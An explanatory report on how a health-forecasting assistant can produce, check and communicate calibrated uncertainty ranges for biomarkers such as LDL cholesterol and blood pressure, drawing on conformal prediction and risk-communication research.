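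In the LDL example, errors have a standard deviation of 15 mg/dL, and the 80% range extends 19 mg/dL either way. To guarantee 80% coverage in every group that makes up at least a tenth of users, the assistant would need an overall miss rate of 0.2 × 0.1, or 2%, which would widen its ranges to about 35 mg/dL either way. Extending the guarantee to groups as small as a hundredth of users would widen them to about 46 mg/dL.

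Neither theorem shows that a given person's range is wrong. If the errors follow the same bell curve for everyone, the range of 19 is right for everyone. Developers can also make a weaker assumption, such as that people with similar characteristics have similar errors, and then approach individual coverage as the data grow. But the guarantee then depends on that assumption, and Zhao and colleagues note that such assumptions are hard to check and help less as the number of characteristics rises.

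### Calibration in many overlapping groups

A developer who names the groups in advance can guarantee much more. Barber and colleagues show that useful ranges can have guaranteed coverage in each named group, such as men under 25, or among patients similar to a given one, as long as the variety of groups is small relative to the amount of data.

The corresponding standard for probabilities is multicalibration, which Gopalan and Hu define as calibration within every group in a rich collection of groups that may overlap. For example, events given a 20% probability should happen about 20% of the time among women over 50, among people with diabetes, and among women over 50 with diabetes.

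A developer can approach this by repeated correction. Suppose an assistant gives some users an average chance of 21% of exceeding an LDL of 140, but 31% of them do. Adding 10 percentage points to each of their forecasts removes the average error in that group. Roth and colleagues show that such a correction reduces the average squared error of all forecasts by:

share of people in the group × (size of the correction)²

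If the group is a fifth of users, the reduction in squared error is 0.2 × 0.1², or 0.002. Squared error can't fall below zero, so the process can make only a limited number of large corrections.

Multicalibration improves on average calibration by preventing an assistant from being consistently wrong about a person's group, but it still doesn't determine that one person's risk. For the 60 people in the table who both exercise and have a family history, one model could give everyone a 4% risk and another 16%. Both could still match the number of heart attacks in each of the three larger groups by giving other people different estimates. With five heart attacks among the 60, the data don't clearly rule out either model.

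### When two models disagree about a person

Roth and colleagues have an answer to such disagreements, at least when they affect many people. Their procedure, called Reconcile, takes two models that estimate the probability of the same yes-or-no event. It works like this:

1. Find everyone for whom the two estimates differ by more than a chosen tolerance. If they are fewer than a chosen share of the population, stop.
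2. Divide them into those to whom model A gives the higher estimate and those to whom model B does.
3. In each group, compare both models' average estimates with the actual rate of the event in fresh data, which neither model has seen.
4. Correct the model with the largest error, weighted by the size of the group, and start again.

Suppose model A predicts an average heart attack risk of 16% for one group of people, model B predicts 4%, and 7% of the group have heart attacks. At least one model must be off by at least half of the 12-point gap. Here A is off by 9 points, so the procedure subtracts 9 points from A's estimates for that group. Each correction makes a model more accurate, and the procedure must end with two models that agree about nearly everyone.

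This requires both sides to accept the same data. Roth and colleagues also stress that it produces agreement, not necessarily truth, because the corrections stop once the models agree. They discuss an objection from the viewpoint of Kasey, who is among the last 1% of people on whom the models still differ. They reply that there are few such people, so a panel of experts could examine each case, or Kasey could be given the benefit of the doubt. Similarly, an assistant could show both estimates and suggest seeing a doctor.

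In *Reconciling Predictive Multiplicity in Practice*, Behzad, Casacuberta and colleagues (2025) ran Reconcile 4,517 times on five datasets about topics such as income, credit and crime. It finished within one to seven rounds, though the theory allowed for hundreds or thousands, and disagreement nearly always fell to zero. But they counted two estimates as disagreeing only if they differed by more than 20 percentage points, so heart attack risks of 4% and 16% would count as agreeing. A developer would need a much smaller tolerance, and halving it roughly quadruples the data the theory requires.

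Behzad and colleagues also extended the method to estimates of treatment effects, which would be useful when two models disagree about the effect of a diet. These estimates are averages among people with the same recorded characteristics, so they don't show how one person will respond. *Reconciling Model Multiplicity for Downstream Decision Making* (2024) adapts the procedure so that models agree on the best action as well as the probability. This matters for someone near a treatment threshold, because a small difference in risk can reverse the advice.

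A different proposal leaves the forecast unchanged and compensates the person if it is wrong. In Zhao and Ermon's *Right Decisions from Wrong Predictions* (2021), a service predicts that a product has a 50% chance of working for Alice. She gains $10 if it works and loses $2 if it doesn't, so she expects to gain $4. She then makes a bet in which she pays the service $6 if the product works and receives $6 if it doesn't. Now she gains $4 in either case, even if the 50% was wrong. This could suit an airline that predicts delays, which is the paper's main application, but it is less suited to health forecasts because a payment doesn't undo harm such as a heart attack.

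### Many forecasts for the same person

All these difficulties arise because each person supplies only one outcome. For a first heart attack that can't change.

Biomarker forecasts are different because one person can supply hundreds of readings, enough to check calibration for that person alone. If an assistant forecasts a man's blood pressure every morning with an 80% range, and only 60 of the first 100 readings fall inside, the ranges are too narrow for him, however well calibrated they are on average across other users. The assistant can then widen his ranges using the methods in the next section.

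How long it takes to check calibration for one person depends on the biomarker. Twenty forecasts give a rough check, which takes three weeks with daily blood pressure readings but five years with LDL tests every three months.

A forecaster can achieve calibration over a long series without assuming anything about how a person's readings behave. Gopalan and Hu describe a 1998 proof of this by Foster and Vohra for yes-or-no events such as "above 140 tomorrow". After *T* forecasts the total calibration error grows no faster than *T*^(2/3), so the average error shrinks at least as fast as 1/*T*^(1/3). Leaving out constants, that limit is 0.37 after 20 forecasts and 0.10 after 1,000. A thousand daily readings take almost three years, and a thousand quarterly LDL tests would take 250 years. In practice the assistant needs far fewer forecasts if a person's readings vary around a steady level, but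 then it is relying on that level staying steady.

Repeated readings from other people can also help. *Distribution-free inference with hierarchical data* (Lee, Barber and Willett, 2023) shows that if the training data include several independent readings per person, a method can control how misses are distributed across people as well as how many there are. The method limits the average of people's squared miss rates. If ranges miss 20% of the time for everyone, the average square is 0.04. If they miss 40% of the time for half the people and never for the rest, the average miss rate is still 20%, but the average square is 0.08. The guarantee applies to a new person with no history, so it is useful on a user's first day. It does not ensure coverage for every individual, and the ranges become noticeably wider when the underlying model fits poorly.

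Calibration for one person is still an average, taken over occasions. Suppose a woman gets 100 forecasts at home and 20 while travelling, and the forecast range contains the actual reading 90 times at home and 6 times while travelling. Her overall coverage is 96 out of 120, or 80%, yet the ranges are unreliable when she travels. Her next reading, like the woman herself, belongs to many groups, such as readings taken on Mondays, in winter, after bad sleep or in the first week of a new medicine. An assistant can check its coverage for occasions that recur often, but it has no record of her first week on a medicine she has never taken.

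Nor can repeated readings calibrate a claim about what a diet does to her, unless she alternates between diets as in an N-of-1 trial.

### What an assistant can claim about its own calibration

The figures in these claims are invented.

| Claim | What could support it |
|---|---|
| "Of the 80% ranges given to users last year, 79% contained the next reading." | A complete record of forecasts and results |
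| "The ranges did about as well for people over 60 with diabetes." | A separate check with enough people in that group |
| "Of your last 40 blood pressure ranges, 31 contained the reading." | Her own record, with no forecasts left out |
| "About 8 in 100 people with your estimated risk have a heart attack within ten years." | Follow-up of people who received that estimate |
| "This range is guaranteed to have an 80% chance of being right for you." | Nothing, without assumptions about the data |
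| "Your true personal risk is 8%." | Nothing |

An assistant can give someone an 80% range before it has any record of forecasts for her. It should explain that the 80% comes from other people's results and, if it has checked its ranges in a group that includes her, name that group. Once it has enough of her own results, it can report those instead.

A good record also doesn't carry over from one kind of forecast to another. Calibrated forecasts of next week's glucose are no evidence that forecasts of next year's LDL are calibrated. A developer that replaces the underlying model also has to start the record again.

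## Working out an honest range for one person

Before anyone can check an assistant's ranges, it has to produce them. Suppose a woman's only LDL test read 150 mg/dL, and she asks what her next test, in three months, will show if she starts a new diet. These inputs are illustrative:

- Among people like her, usual LDL levels average 130 mg/dL with a standard deviation (SD) of 30.
- A single reading varies around a person's usual level with an SD of 12.
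- The diet lowers LDL by 10 on average, and individual responses have an SD of 6.

An assistant would take the 12 from studies of repeated measurements and the 6 from trials. The calculation treats all three spreads as independent bell curves.

### From one reading to a range

Her usual level is probably a little below 150 because of regression to the mean. Partial pooling gives her reading a weight of 30²/(30² + 12²), or 0.86, so the estimate is 130 + 0.86 × 20 = 147. *Estimating an Individual's True Cholesterol Level and Response to Intervention* (Irwig, Glasziou and colleagues, 1991) applied the same reasoning to cholesterol and found that the interval for a person's true level is wide, and lopsided around extreme readings. The 90% range for her usual level runs from 129 to 166, or from 21 below her reading to 16 above it.

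Subtracting the diet's average effect gives a forecast of 137. Three sources of error surround it:

| Source | SD | Variance |
|---|---|---|
| Her usual level, estimated from one reading | 11.1 | 30² × 12²/(30² + 12²) = 124 |
| Her response to the diet | 6 | 6² = 36 |
| Noise in the next reading | 12 | 12² = 144 |
| Total | 17.4 | 304 |

A 90% interval extends 1.645 SDs either way, so hers is 137.2 ± 28.7, or about 109 to 166 mg/dL.

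Nearly half of the variance is noise in a blood test she hasn't had yet, and no information about her can remove it. Her individual response, which personalised diets try to predict, contributes only 12%. Knowing her response exactly would shrink the range by less than 2 mg/dL on each side.

On these figures, her next reading has about a 77% chance of being below 150 with the diet. Without the diet the chance is 57%, because her usual level is probably below 150 already. So if 100 women in her position started the diet, about 77 would have a next reading below 150, and about 57 would have had one anyway.

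The range would be narrower if it described her usual level on the diet instead of her next reading. Leaving out the 144 gives 116 to 158. *Prediction-Powered Conditional Inference* (2026) argues that this kind of range is often more useful for decisions, because a range for one noisy outcome can be too wide to act on. That is right for treatment, since a doctor treats the usual level and not one morning's result. But the woman asked about her next test, and the narrower range would contain that result only 77% of the time. Tan and McBeth (2026), in *Uncertainty quantification in neural network-based glucose prediction for diabetes*, criticise an earlier glucose model for a similar mistake, because its ranges included only epistemic uncertainty and left out the chance variation in the outcome.

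More tests before the diet would help, up to a point. This table assumes that they also average 150:

| Tests before the diet | Estimated usual level | Forecast on the diet | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 147 | 137 | 109 to 166 |
| 2 | 149 | 139 | 113 to 164 |
| 4 | 149 | 139 | 115 to 163 |
| Unlimited | 150 | 140 | 118 to 162 |

The second test narrows the range by about 3 mg/dL on each side, more than the third and fourth tests combined. The tests should be at least a few days apart, because two samples from the same morning are both affected by anything unusual about that morning.

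### What the sum leaves out

The calculation assumes that she follows the diet as well as the trial's participants did. If there is a 50% chance that she gives it up within weeks, the forecast rises from 137 to 142 and the interval becomes about 113 to 171, which hardly changes its width. Poor adherence mostly makes the forecast too optimistic, so it is better to allow for it by moving the centre of the range than by widening the range.

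The trial may not apply to her either. If its participants ate a lot of saturated fat and she already eats little, the average effect for people like her might be 4 mg/dL instead of 10, which would move the interval to between 115 and 172. Imprecision in the trial's result matters much less, since a 95% margin of 5 mg/dL on the average effect would add only about 6 to the variance of 304.

The range also depends on the choice of model. Comparing her with a group that averages 110 instead of 130 would lower her estimated usual level only from 147 to 144, because the estimate depends mostly on her own reading. The choice of group matters less here than it did for the heart attack risks in the previous section. The range is more sensitive to the noise figure. If LDL readings in people like her really vary with an SD of 18, the interval from 109 to 166 would contain the next reading about 76%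 of the time instead of 90%.

Her usual level could also drift over three months for reasons unrelated to the diet. A drift with an SD of 8 would widen the interval to 106–169. An assistant can add a term for each such source of variation if it has a figure, but it often won't have one.

### Learning the range from past errors

Software can learn a range directly from data instead of adding up the sources of uncertainty. In quantile prediction, a model estimates the level that 5% of readings fall below and the level that 95% fall below, and reports the two as a 90% interval. It is trained with an asymmetric penalty called the pinball loss. For the upper limit, the penalty is 0.95 for each mg/dL a reading is above the limit and 0.05 for each mg/dL it is below. Raising the limit by 1 mg/dL therefore reduces the penalty by 0.95 for each reading above it and increases the penalty by 0.05 for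 each reading below it. These changes cancel out when 95% of readings are below the limit.

Quantile prediction doesn't assume a bell curve, and it can give a wider range to someone whose readings are harder to predict. But it doesn't guarantee that those ranges will be accurate for new people. Other ways of estimating a neural network's uncertainty are no more reliable. Tan and McBeth compared six neural networks that forecast glucose 30 minutes ahead for 25 people with type 1 diabetes, and the average gap between stated and actual coverage ranged from 3 to 10 percentage points.

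Split conformal prediction corrects such ranges using errors on people the model has never seen. Angelopoulos and Bates (2021), in *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification*, describe the general recipe. For LDL it could work like this:

1. Train the forecasting model on some people and set aside others, say 99, whose later results are known.
2. For each of the 99, divide the size of the forecast's error by the SD that the model gave for that person. This is the person's score.
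3. Sort the scores and take the 90th smallest. Suppose it is 1.9.
4. Give each new person the forecast plus or minus 1.9 of her own SDs.

The woman's SD is 17.4, so her interval becomes 137 ± 33, or 104 to 170. The bell curve's multiplier of 1.645 was too small for the errors people actually had.

This works because, if a new person is comparable to the 99, her score is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the combined order, so it has a 90% chance of being among the lowest 90. With *n* people set aside and a permitted miss rate of *α*, the cutoff is the score in place (*n* + 1)(1 − *α*), rounded up. Coverage is then at least 1 − *α* and, if no scores tie, at most 1 − *α* + 1/(*n* + 1), which here means between 90% and 91%. This holds for any model, but a bad model produces very wide ranges. With fewer than nine people set aside, a 90% range has to be infinite.

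Quantile models and conformal prediction combine well. *Conformal prediction quantifies wearable cuffless blood pressure with certainty* describes a quantile model for blood pressure readings from a wearable device, followed by a conformal step that widens or narrows the predicted range by the same amount at each end.

A conformal step can also capture much of what the sum left out. If the 99 people all started this diet, their errors already include the effects of poor adherence, drift and a badly fitting trial. But most of the follow-up data a developer can get comes from people who carried on as usual, and if the 1.9 came from such data, it would not account for any of these problems.

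### What the conformal guarantee averages over

Lee and Ren (2025) point out in *Conditional predictive inference with L^k-coverage control* that the 90% is an average over hypothetical patients, which is the limit on individual guarantees from the previous section. Scaling the range by each person's SD helps in practice. Without this scaling, the method gives everyone the same width. In a clinical task described in *CASCADE Conformal Prediction* (2026), straightforward and highly ambiguous patients received identical margins. Coverage was 84% against a target of 80%, so the method looked safe overall, but its ranges didn't show which cases were hard.

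The guarantee also averages over the different groups of people who could be set aside for calibration. In *A Critical Perspective on Finite Sample Conformal Prediction Theory in Medical Applications*, Kladny, Schölkopf and colleagues (2025) calibrated a classifier of tissue images many times, using a different set of ten images each time. They aimed for 90% coverage, but 19% of the sets gave less than 85%. With sets of 200, this shortfall disappeared. A developer usually calibrates once and then serves thousands of people, so one unlucky set would affect them all. With 99 people set aside, coverage would typically be off by about 3 percentage points.

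Developers can calibrate ranges separately for different groups, as long as each group has enough people. An obvious way for an assistant to group people is by how much it knows about them. *Missingness-Aware Conformal Prediction Under Cross-Hospital Distribution Shift* (You, Ou and colleagues, 2026) tested this on predictions of death in intensive care, calibrating separately for patients with and without a particular measurement. The larger of the two groups' coverage errors shrank by a median of 1.9 percentage points across six comparisons. But the gain was smaller within individual hospitals, and for one model it reversed. In the pooled results, ranges that were too narrow at one hospital had cancelled out ranges that were too wide at another.

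### A new drug or a new sensor

Conformal prediction requires the new person to be exchangeable with the people set aside, meaning that swapping her with one of them would not change the probabilities. Starting a new drug can violate this requirement. In the trials that HealthFormer's developers used for comparison, atorvastatin lowered LDL by about 37%. The same reduction would take the woman's LDL from 147 to about 93, below the range of 109 to 166.

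A new sensor can also make a forecast range less reliable, even if nothing in the body has changed. If a glucose forecast has an 80% range of plus or minus 20 mg/dL and the new sensor reads 15 mg/dL higher than the old one, the range will contain only about 61% of readings.

Coverage can fall far below its target when a model is used on patients from a different hospital. In *Calibration, Uncertainty Communication, and Deployment Readiness in CKD Risk Prediction*, Eniolade (2026) trained five models to recognise chronic kidney disease, using data from 400 patients at a hospital in Vellore, India, and applied conformal prediction with a target of 90% coverage. Coverage was 80% to 98% on held-out patients from the same data, but 21% to 25% on 97 patients from a Boston hospital. The test was deliberately harsh, and it involved diagnosis rather than forecasting. The disease was much rarer in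 Boston, and seven of the 24 inputs were missing there, so Eniolade filled them in with typical values from the Indian data.

The outputs didn't always show that anything was wrong. One model gave a definite answer for each Boston patient and was wrong about 76% of them. Another returned an empty set for 53%, which is at least a usable warning because it means that neither "disease" nor "no disease" fitted well enough.

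Good coverage before a change in the data doesn't predict how well a method will perform afterwards. *Diagnosing Conformal Prediction Failures Under Distribution Shift* (2026), a case study of the COVID-19 pandemic, reports coverage of 84% to nearly 100% in validation and 12% to 100% afterwards. Standard statistical tests detected a shift in every task, including those where coverage held up, so they could not identify which shifts severely reduced coverage.

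### Updating as her results arrive

New results can improve both the forecast and the width of the range. Suppose the woman follows the diet for three months and her LDL is then 120 mg/dL, 17 below the forecast. Dividing that gap in proportion to the variances in the table attributes about 8 mg/dL (144/304 of it) to noise in the new reading, 7 to her usual level having been lower than estimated, and only 2 to a stronger response than average. The estimate of her response moves from −10 to −12, and her next forecast on the diet is 128, with a 90% interval of 104 to 153.

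More elaborate models do something similar. *Adaptive Shrinkage Estimation For Personalized Deep Kernel Regression In Modeling Brain Trajectories* (Tassopoulou, Shou and Davatzikos, 2025) forecasts the sizes of brain regions by combining a population model with one fitted to the person's own scans. A third model, trained on other people's histories, sets the weights and generally gives the personal model more weight as scans accumulate. Setting the weights from each person's own short history worked worst, because it fitted the noise.

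The forecasts were more accurate than the comparison methods', but their ranges were too narrow. On a bell curve, bands of two SDs either way should contain about 95% of values, but for the three regions in the main comparison they contained 80% to 86%. One likely reason is that the formula treats the two models' errors as independent. Averaging two forecasts that each have an SD of 15 gives an SD of about 11 if their errors are independent, but 15 if their errors are identical.

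Adaptive conformal inference adjusts the width itself. Gibbs and Candès (2021), in *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift*, proposed updating the permitted miss rate after each result:

next *α* = current *α* + *γ* × (target miss rate − miss)

Here "miss" is 1 if the reading fell outside the range and 0 if it fell inside, and *γ* is the step size, which they set at 0.005. A miss lowers *α*, which widens the next range, and a hit raises *α* slightly.

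The 80% blood pressure ranges for the man in the previous section contained only 60 of his 100 readings. He had 40 misses where 20 were expected, which lowers *α* by 0.005 × (40 − 20) = 0.10, from 0.20 to 0.10. The software now gives him the ranges it previously labeled 90%. If his errors follow a bell curve, these contain about 72% of his readings, which is still below 80%, so the software keeps widening them.

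The guarantee makes no assumption about how the readings behave. After *T* readings, the gap between the actual and target miss rates is at most:

(larger of *α*₁ and 1 − *α*₁, plus *γ*) / (*T* × *γ*)

where *α*₁ is the starting value. For a 90% range this is 181/*T*. After a dozen blood tests the limit is about 15, which is no limit at all, since a miss rate can't exceed 1. Getting within 10 percentage points takes about 1,810 readings. A glucose sensor that reports every five minutes supplies those in under a week. A larger step size needs fewer readings but makes the ranges jump about.

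Even with enough readings, the guarantee covers only the long-run average. Software could meet it by alternating between ranges too wide to be useful and ranges that are far too narrow. The method also responds to a sensor that reads 15 mg/dL too high by widening the range, when it would be better to subtract the 15. In the pandemic case study, adaptive ranges regained their coverage but became much less informative. Gibbs and Candès tested their method on stock prices and one other dataset, not on health measurements.

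Later work has made the approach more practical. *Conformal Inference for Online Prediction with Arbitrary Distribution Shifts* (2022) proves short-term bounds without knowing in advance how fast conditions will change. *conformalForecast* (2026), a package for the statistical language R, adds new readings without altering the ranges already issued. Any assistant should do the same, because its past ranges are not evidence of its accuracy if it can revise them.

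### Tests at irregular times

Most conformal methods for a series of measurements assume a fixed schedule, but people have blood tests at irregular times. Tassopoulou, Stamouli and colleagues (2025), in *Uncertainty-Calibrated Prediction of Randomly-Timed Biomarker Trajectories with Conformal Bands*, solve this by giving each person in the calibration group a single score, however many visits they made. The score is the person's largest error at any visit, measured in the model's SDs for that visit. Ordinary split conformal prediction then turns these scores into a band over time that has at least a 90% chance of containing all of a new person's measurements, whenever they are taken.

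A 90% chance that all the ranges are right is a stronger claim than a 90% chance for each one. If the woman had three tests and the forecast errors were independent, three separate 90% ranges would all be right only 73% of the time. To reach 90% for the set, each range would have to extend about 37 mg/dL either way instead of 29. In practice the errors would be correlated, because all three forecasts use the same estimate of her usual level, so the ranges would need less widening than this.

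A test of the method used data from 2,200 people to forecast two brain measurements linked to Alzheimer's disease. Of five forecasting models, two had bands that were wider than necessary, and three, including a quantile model, had bands that contained the true value less than 90% of the time. The conformal step brought all five close to 90%. Calibrating everyone together still left coverage too low for several groups, including people with mild cognitive impairment and Asian participants. Calibrating each group separately raised their coverage to 90%.

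The method has not been tried on blood tests, and its guarantee may not hold at new clinics or with new scanning protocols. It also requires new users to be tested in much the same pattern as the calibration group. If an app prompts people to test twice as often, each person's results have more chances to fall outside the band. The band also does not adapt to a person's results as they come in.

### When to withhold a number

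All these methods produce a range for anyone, so a developer needs rules for when not to show it. Three rules follow from the arithmetic and the failures above.

**The inputs are unlike the training data.** An assistant should withhold a forecast if the person is outside the range of ages or levels in the calibration data, takes a drug that few people in it took, has recently changed sensors, or lacks a measurement the model relies on. Statistical alarms can't show whether a change is harmful, so the cautious choice is to stop forecasting until there are new results to check. In the meantime, the assistant can show the person's latest reading with its ordinary variation and the new drug's average effect in a trial. After a change of sensor, a finger-prick test or using both sensors for a few days would reveal any offset.

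When a single reading barely narrows the population's range, an assistant should give that range, labelled as such, and suggest repeating the measurement. Before the woman had any test, the assistant could have said only that readings among people like her mostly lie between 77 and 183. One test roughly halves the width of that range, so her forecast is worth giving. For some other measurements, a single reading adds very little. Repeated responses to a meal on the NIH ward had an intraclass correlation of 0.28, so one reading still leaves √(1 − 0.28²), or 96%, of the original width.

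Riley, Collins and colleagues (2025), in *A decomposition of Fisher’s information to inform sample size*, argue that developers should not recommend a model for individuals if its risk estimates are unacceptably uncertain. In their example, a model of acute kidney injury developed on 795 people, the 95% interval around a person's risk would average 13 percentage points wide for White patients and 35 for Asian patients. A strict limit on uncertainty would leave many more Asian patients without an estimate, and the remedy is to collect more data on them.

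**The diet's average effect is smaller than the noise.** With a noise SD of 12, the reference change value is 33 mg/dL, more than three times the average effect. The assistant can still forecast her next LDL, because the range from 109 to 166 accounts for the noise. It should not tell her to expect a fall of 10 between two tests, or treat the second test as proof of whether the diet worked. It can quote the 10 as a trial average, and suggest repeated tests before and during the diet if she wants to measure her own response.

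The same rule can set the date of the next test. *Diabetes screening intervals based on risk stratification* treats a repeat HbA1c test as informative once people's trends have diverged by more than the short-term variation in one person's results. If people's LDL trends differed with an SD of 4 mg/dL a year, they would take three years to diverge by as much as short-term variation with an SD of 12 mg/dL. Yearly tests would mostly record that variation. HealthDay's *Individual Cholesterol Levels Vary in Short-Term* reports that cholesterol varied by at least 7% in the short term among 9,014 heart patients in a trial of pravastatin, a statin, so an apparent rise at a yearly test could easily be a false alarm.

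When an assistant withholds some predictions, this changes how often the ranges it still gives contain the true outcome. If it answers only the easier cases, a multiplier calibrated on everyone will usually make their ranges too wide, but if its rules mistakenly select harder cases, the ranges will usually be too narrow. The developer should first apply the same rules to the calibration group, then calculate the ranges from the people who pass.

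## Saying it in words, numbers and pictures

The woman whose only LDL test read 150 mg/dL has a forecast of about 137 for her next test on the diet, with a 90% range from 109 to 166. Her assistant could give her the estimate and the range, say only that the result is uncertain, or draw a picture. Researchers have compared these options in many experiments, but mostly with news statistics, drug side effects and disease risks rather than forecasts of people's own blood tests.

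### Ranges cost less trust than caveats

Developers may worry that people will stop believing a number if an assistant admits it is uncertain. *The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers* (van der Bles, van der Linden and colleagues, 2020) reports five experiments on this question with 5,780 people. In the first, 1,122 people read a short text about UK unemployment, tigers in India or global warming. One group saw only a figure, such as 1,484,000 unemployed. Another also saw a range, from 1,413,000 to 1,555,000. A third read that the figure was uncertain and "could be somewhat higher or lower".

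Trust in the figure averaged 4.52 on a seven-point scale when it appeared alone, 4.31 with the range and 3.51 with the verbal caveat. Across the four online experiments, the range lowered trust by 0.15 standard deviations and the caveat by 0.55. In the fifth experiment, 1,531 readers of the BBC News website saw a real article on unemployment. Adding "between 3.7% and 4.1%" to a rate of 3.9% made the figure seem slightly less certain but had no significant effect on trust.

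In the third experiment, a range significantly reduced trust when it appeared alone, but not when it appeared beside a central figure. Putting "estimated" before the number had no effect, apparently because readers didn't take it as a sign of uncertainty. An assistant that says only "about 137" probably tells the woman nothing about how far off that number could be.

Kerr, van der Bles and colleagues (2023), in *The effects of communicating uncertainty around statistics, on public trust*, found a similar pattern among 10,519 people in 12 countries early in the COVID-19 pandemic. Their second study, of 2,309 UK adults, is closer to an assistant's task because it included a forecast. Some participants read that about 591 people a day would die in the coming week, and others also saw a range from 371 to 1,081. The range did not reduce trust, but a verbal caveat did.

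However, people who saw that range rated the forecast as no more uncertain than people who saw 591 alone did, which may be part of why they still trusted it. Similarly, when van der Bles and colleagues halved or doubled the width of a range, people's sense of how uncertain the figure was did not change significantly. Someone who has never seen an LDL forecast can't tell whether 109 to 166 is a wide range, so the assistant has to say that it is.

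In *Alternative Presentations of Overall and Statistical Uncertainty for Adults' Understanding*, Holst, Woloshin and colleagues (2025) randomly assigned adults in the United States and Norway to read different summaries of a trial on whether wearing glasses helps prevent COVID-19. Participants then chose the statement that best matched the result, from options such as one saying that glasses may reduce the risk a little but might reduce it a lot. Between 21% and 36% chose correctly if their summary included a margin of error, compared with 0% to 4% if it did not. Because most people who saw the margin of error still chose the wrong statement, an assistant should explain the range in a sentence rather than expect users to work out its meaning from two numbers.

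Plain language about the strength of the evidence also helped. In the United States, 37% of those who read it understood how uncertain the benefit was, compared with 21% of those whose summary left it out. In Norway, the figures were 53% and 42%.

### How people read "likely"

People disagree widely about what words such as "likely" mean, though these words seem friendlier than percentages. *Imprecision and Preferences in Interpretation of Verbal Probabilities in Health* (Andreadis, Chan and colleagues, 2021) reviewed 33 studies of how laypeople interpret such words or whether they prefer them to numbers. The individual answers in this table come from four of those studies.

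| Word | Average interpretation | Range of individual answers |
|---|---|---|
| Rare | 10% | 0 to 80% |
| Unlikely | 18% | 0 to 85% |
| Common | 59% | 10 to 100% |
| Probable | 70% | 20 to 100% |
| Very likely | 84% | 20 to 100% |

The woman has a 77% chance of a reading below 150 with the diet and a 57% chance without it. An assistant could reasonably say "probably" in both cases, which would hide the difference the diet makes.

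Official definitions haven't solved the problem. In European drug leaflets, "rare" means a risk between 0.01% and 0.1%, but the average reader takes it to mean a risk at least 100 times higher. Büchter, Fechtelpeter and colleagues (2014), in *Words or numbers?*, reviewed ten randomised trials and found that describing the risk of side effects in words led people to overestimate it. A separate key that translates the words into numbers should make people's interpretations more consistent, but Wintle, Fraser and colleagues (2019), in *Verbal probabilities*, note that people often ignore such keys. They tested four formats on 924 people, including one that put the numbers next to the word, as in "very unlikely (5–20%)".

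Most patients seem to want numbers. Andreadis and colleagues found that in 10 of 12 samples, a majority preferred numbers, either alone or with words. People who are less comfortable with numbers may feel differently, but many of the studies recorded too little about their participants to show how much education or numeracy affects this preference.

### Percentages and counts of people

An assistant can express the same probability as 77% or as 77 people in 100. *Presenting quantitative information about decision outcomes*, a guide for developers of patient decision aids, accepts either form if the statement specifies the group and the time period. It advises against sentences such as "The chance of developing diabetes is 10%" because they don't specify which group the 10% refers to.

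Counts have a clearer advantage when people combine several probabilities. According to *Beyond Fracture Probability* (2026), doctors often made mistakes when they used percentages to work out what a positive test result meant, but did far better with counts of patients. The risk with counts is denominator neglect, where readers notice the first number and ignore the total. This makes "15 in 20" and "57 in 100" hard to compare, so an assistant should use the same total for both.

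Neither form shows whether a risk is high. The same paper reports that patients often regard a fracture risk of 20% or more as low or intermediate, although doctors consider it high. *Presenting decision-relevant numerical information to Dutch women aged 50–70* tested several formats for the results of breast cancer treatment and found that none led to significantly better understanding than the others.

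The woman's question also requires a comparison, which can be harder than reading a single probability. *How Difference Tasks Are Affected by Probability Format, Part 2* (Benda, Zikmund-Fisher and colleagues, 2025) reviews more than 100 studies of such comparisons, separately from studies of single probabilities. Hearing the comparison figure, 57, probably matters more for her than whether the first figure is given as 77% or 77 in 100.

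### Twenty dots instead of a bar

The usual picture of a range is an error bar, here a line from 109 to 166 with a mark at 137. *Uncertainty as a Form of Transparency* (2020) says error bars are fairly easy to read but can overemphasise the range inside the bar. They also don't show that 140 is much more likely than 165.

A quantile dotplot shows the forecast as a set of equally likely results, often 20 dots that each stand for a 5% chance. This one uses the woman's two forecasts:

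| Next LDL (mg/dL) | On the diet | Without the diet |
|---|---|---|
| 100–109 | ● | |
| 110–119 | ●● | ● |
| 120–129 | ●●●● | ●● |
| 130–139 | ●●●● | ●●●● |
| 140–149 | ●●●● | ●●●● |
| 150–159 | ●●● | ●●●●● |
| 160–169 | ● | ●● |
| 170–179 | ● | ●● |

She can count 15 dots below 150 with the diet and 11 without it. She can do the same for any other level she and her doctor care about, which an error bar doesn't allow.

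*MetaExplorer* (2023), which describes a tool for comparing studies, cites several experiments in which people drew better statistical conclusions from quantile dotplots than from intervals. But readers need a sentence explaining the dots. In a pilot for *From Delays to Densities* (2024), participants who had never seen a quantile dotplot found it fuzzier than a smooth curve. In a second pilot, participants received an explanation first and ranked the dotplot as more concrete than the curve.

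Animated plots, which show possible results one after another, are harder to recommend. *Uncertainty as a Form of Transparency* reports that they helped people compare uncertain quantities more accurately than error bars did. For health information, though, a 2024 commentary on a large review states its conclusion in its title: *Insufficient evidence for interactive or animated graphics for communicating probability*.

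### Why a range can worry people

Many people prefer a known risk to an unknown one, even when the unknown one may be no worse. They would rather bet on drawing red from an urn with 50 red and 50 black balls than from one with an unknown mix of the two. This preference is called ambiguity aversion. Paul Han, a doctor who studies medical uncertainty, has examined how it affects patients.

*Communicating uncertainty about facts, numbers and science*, a review by van der Bles and colleagues, describes studies of how people react to a risk given as a range. In focus groups with 48 American adults, most found a colon cancer risk of "somewhere between 5% and 13%" more worrying than a risk of "9%", though some felt the opposite or didn't mind either way. In a later experiment, a range in text increased worry compared with a single figure, while a range on a bar graph reduced it. A follow-up found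 no significant difference between text alone and text plus a graph, so the calming effect of the graph is uncertain.

The people who saw a range in that experiment saw no central estimate. Van der Bles and colleagues found that a range without one reduces trust, so some of the worry may come from the missing estimate rather than from the uncertainty.

Reactions to uncertainty also vary with personality. The European Food Safety Authority's *Guidance on Communication of Uncertainty in Scientific Assessments* reports that less optimistic people worried more about Han's ranges. *Evidence that perceptions of and tolerance for medical ambiguity are distinct constructs*, an analysis of a US national survey, distinguishes seeing medical advice as ambiguous from being bothered by the ambiguity. An assistant therefore can't assume that a user who asks many questions about uncertainty is distressed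 by it.

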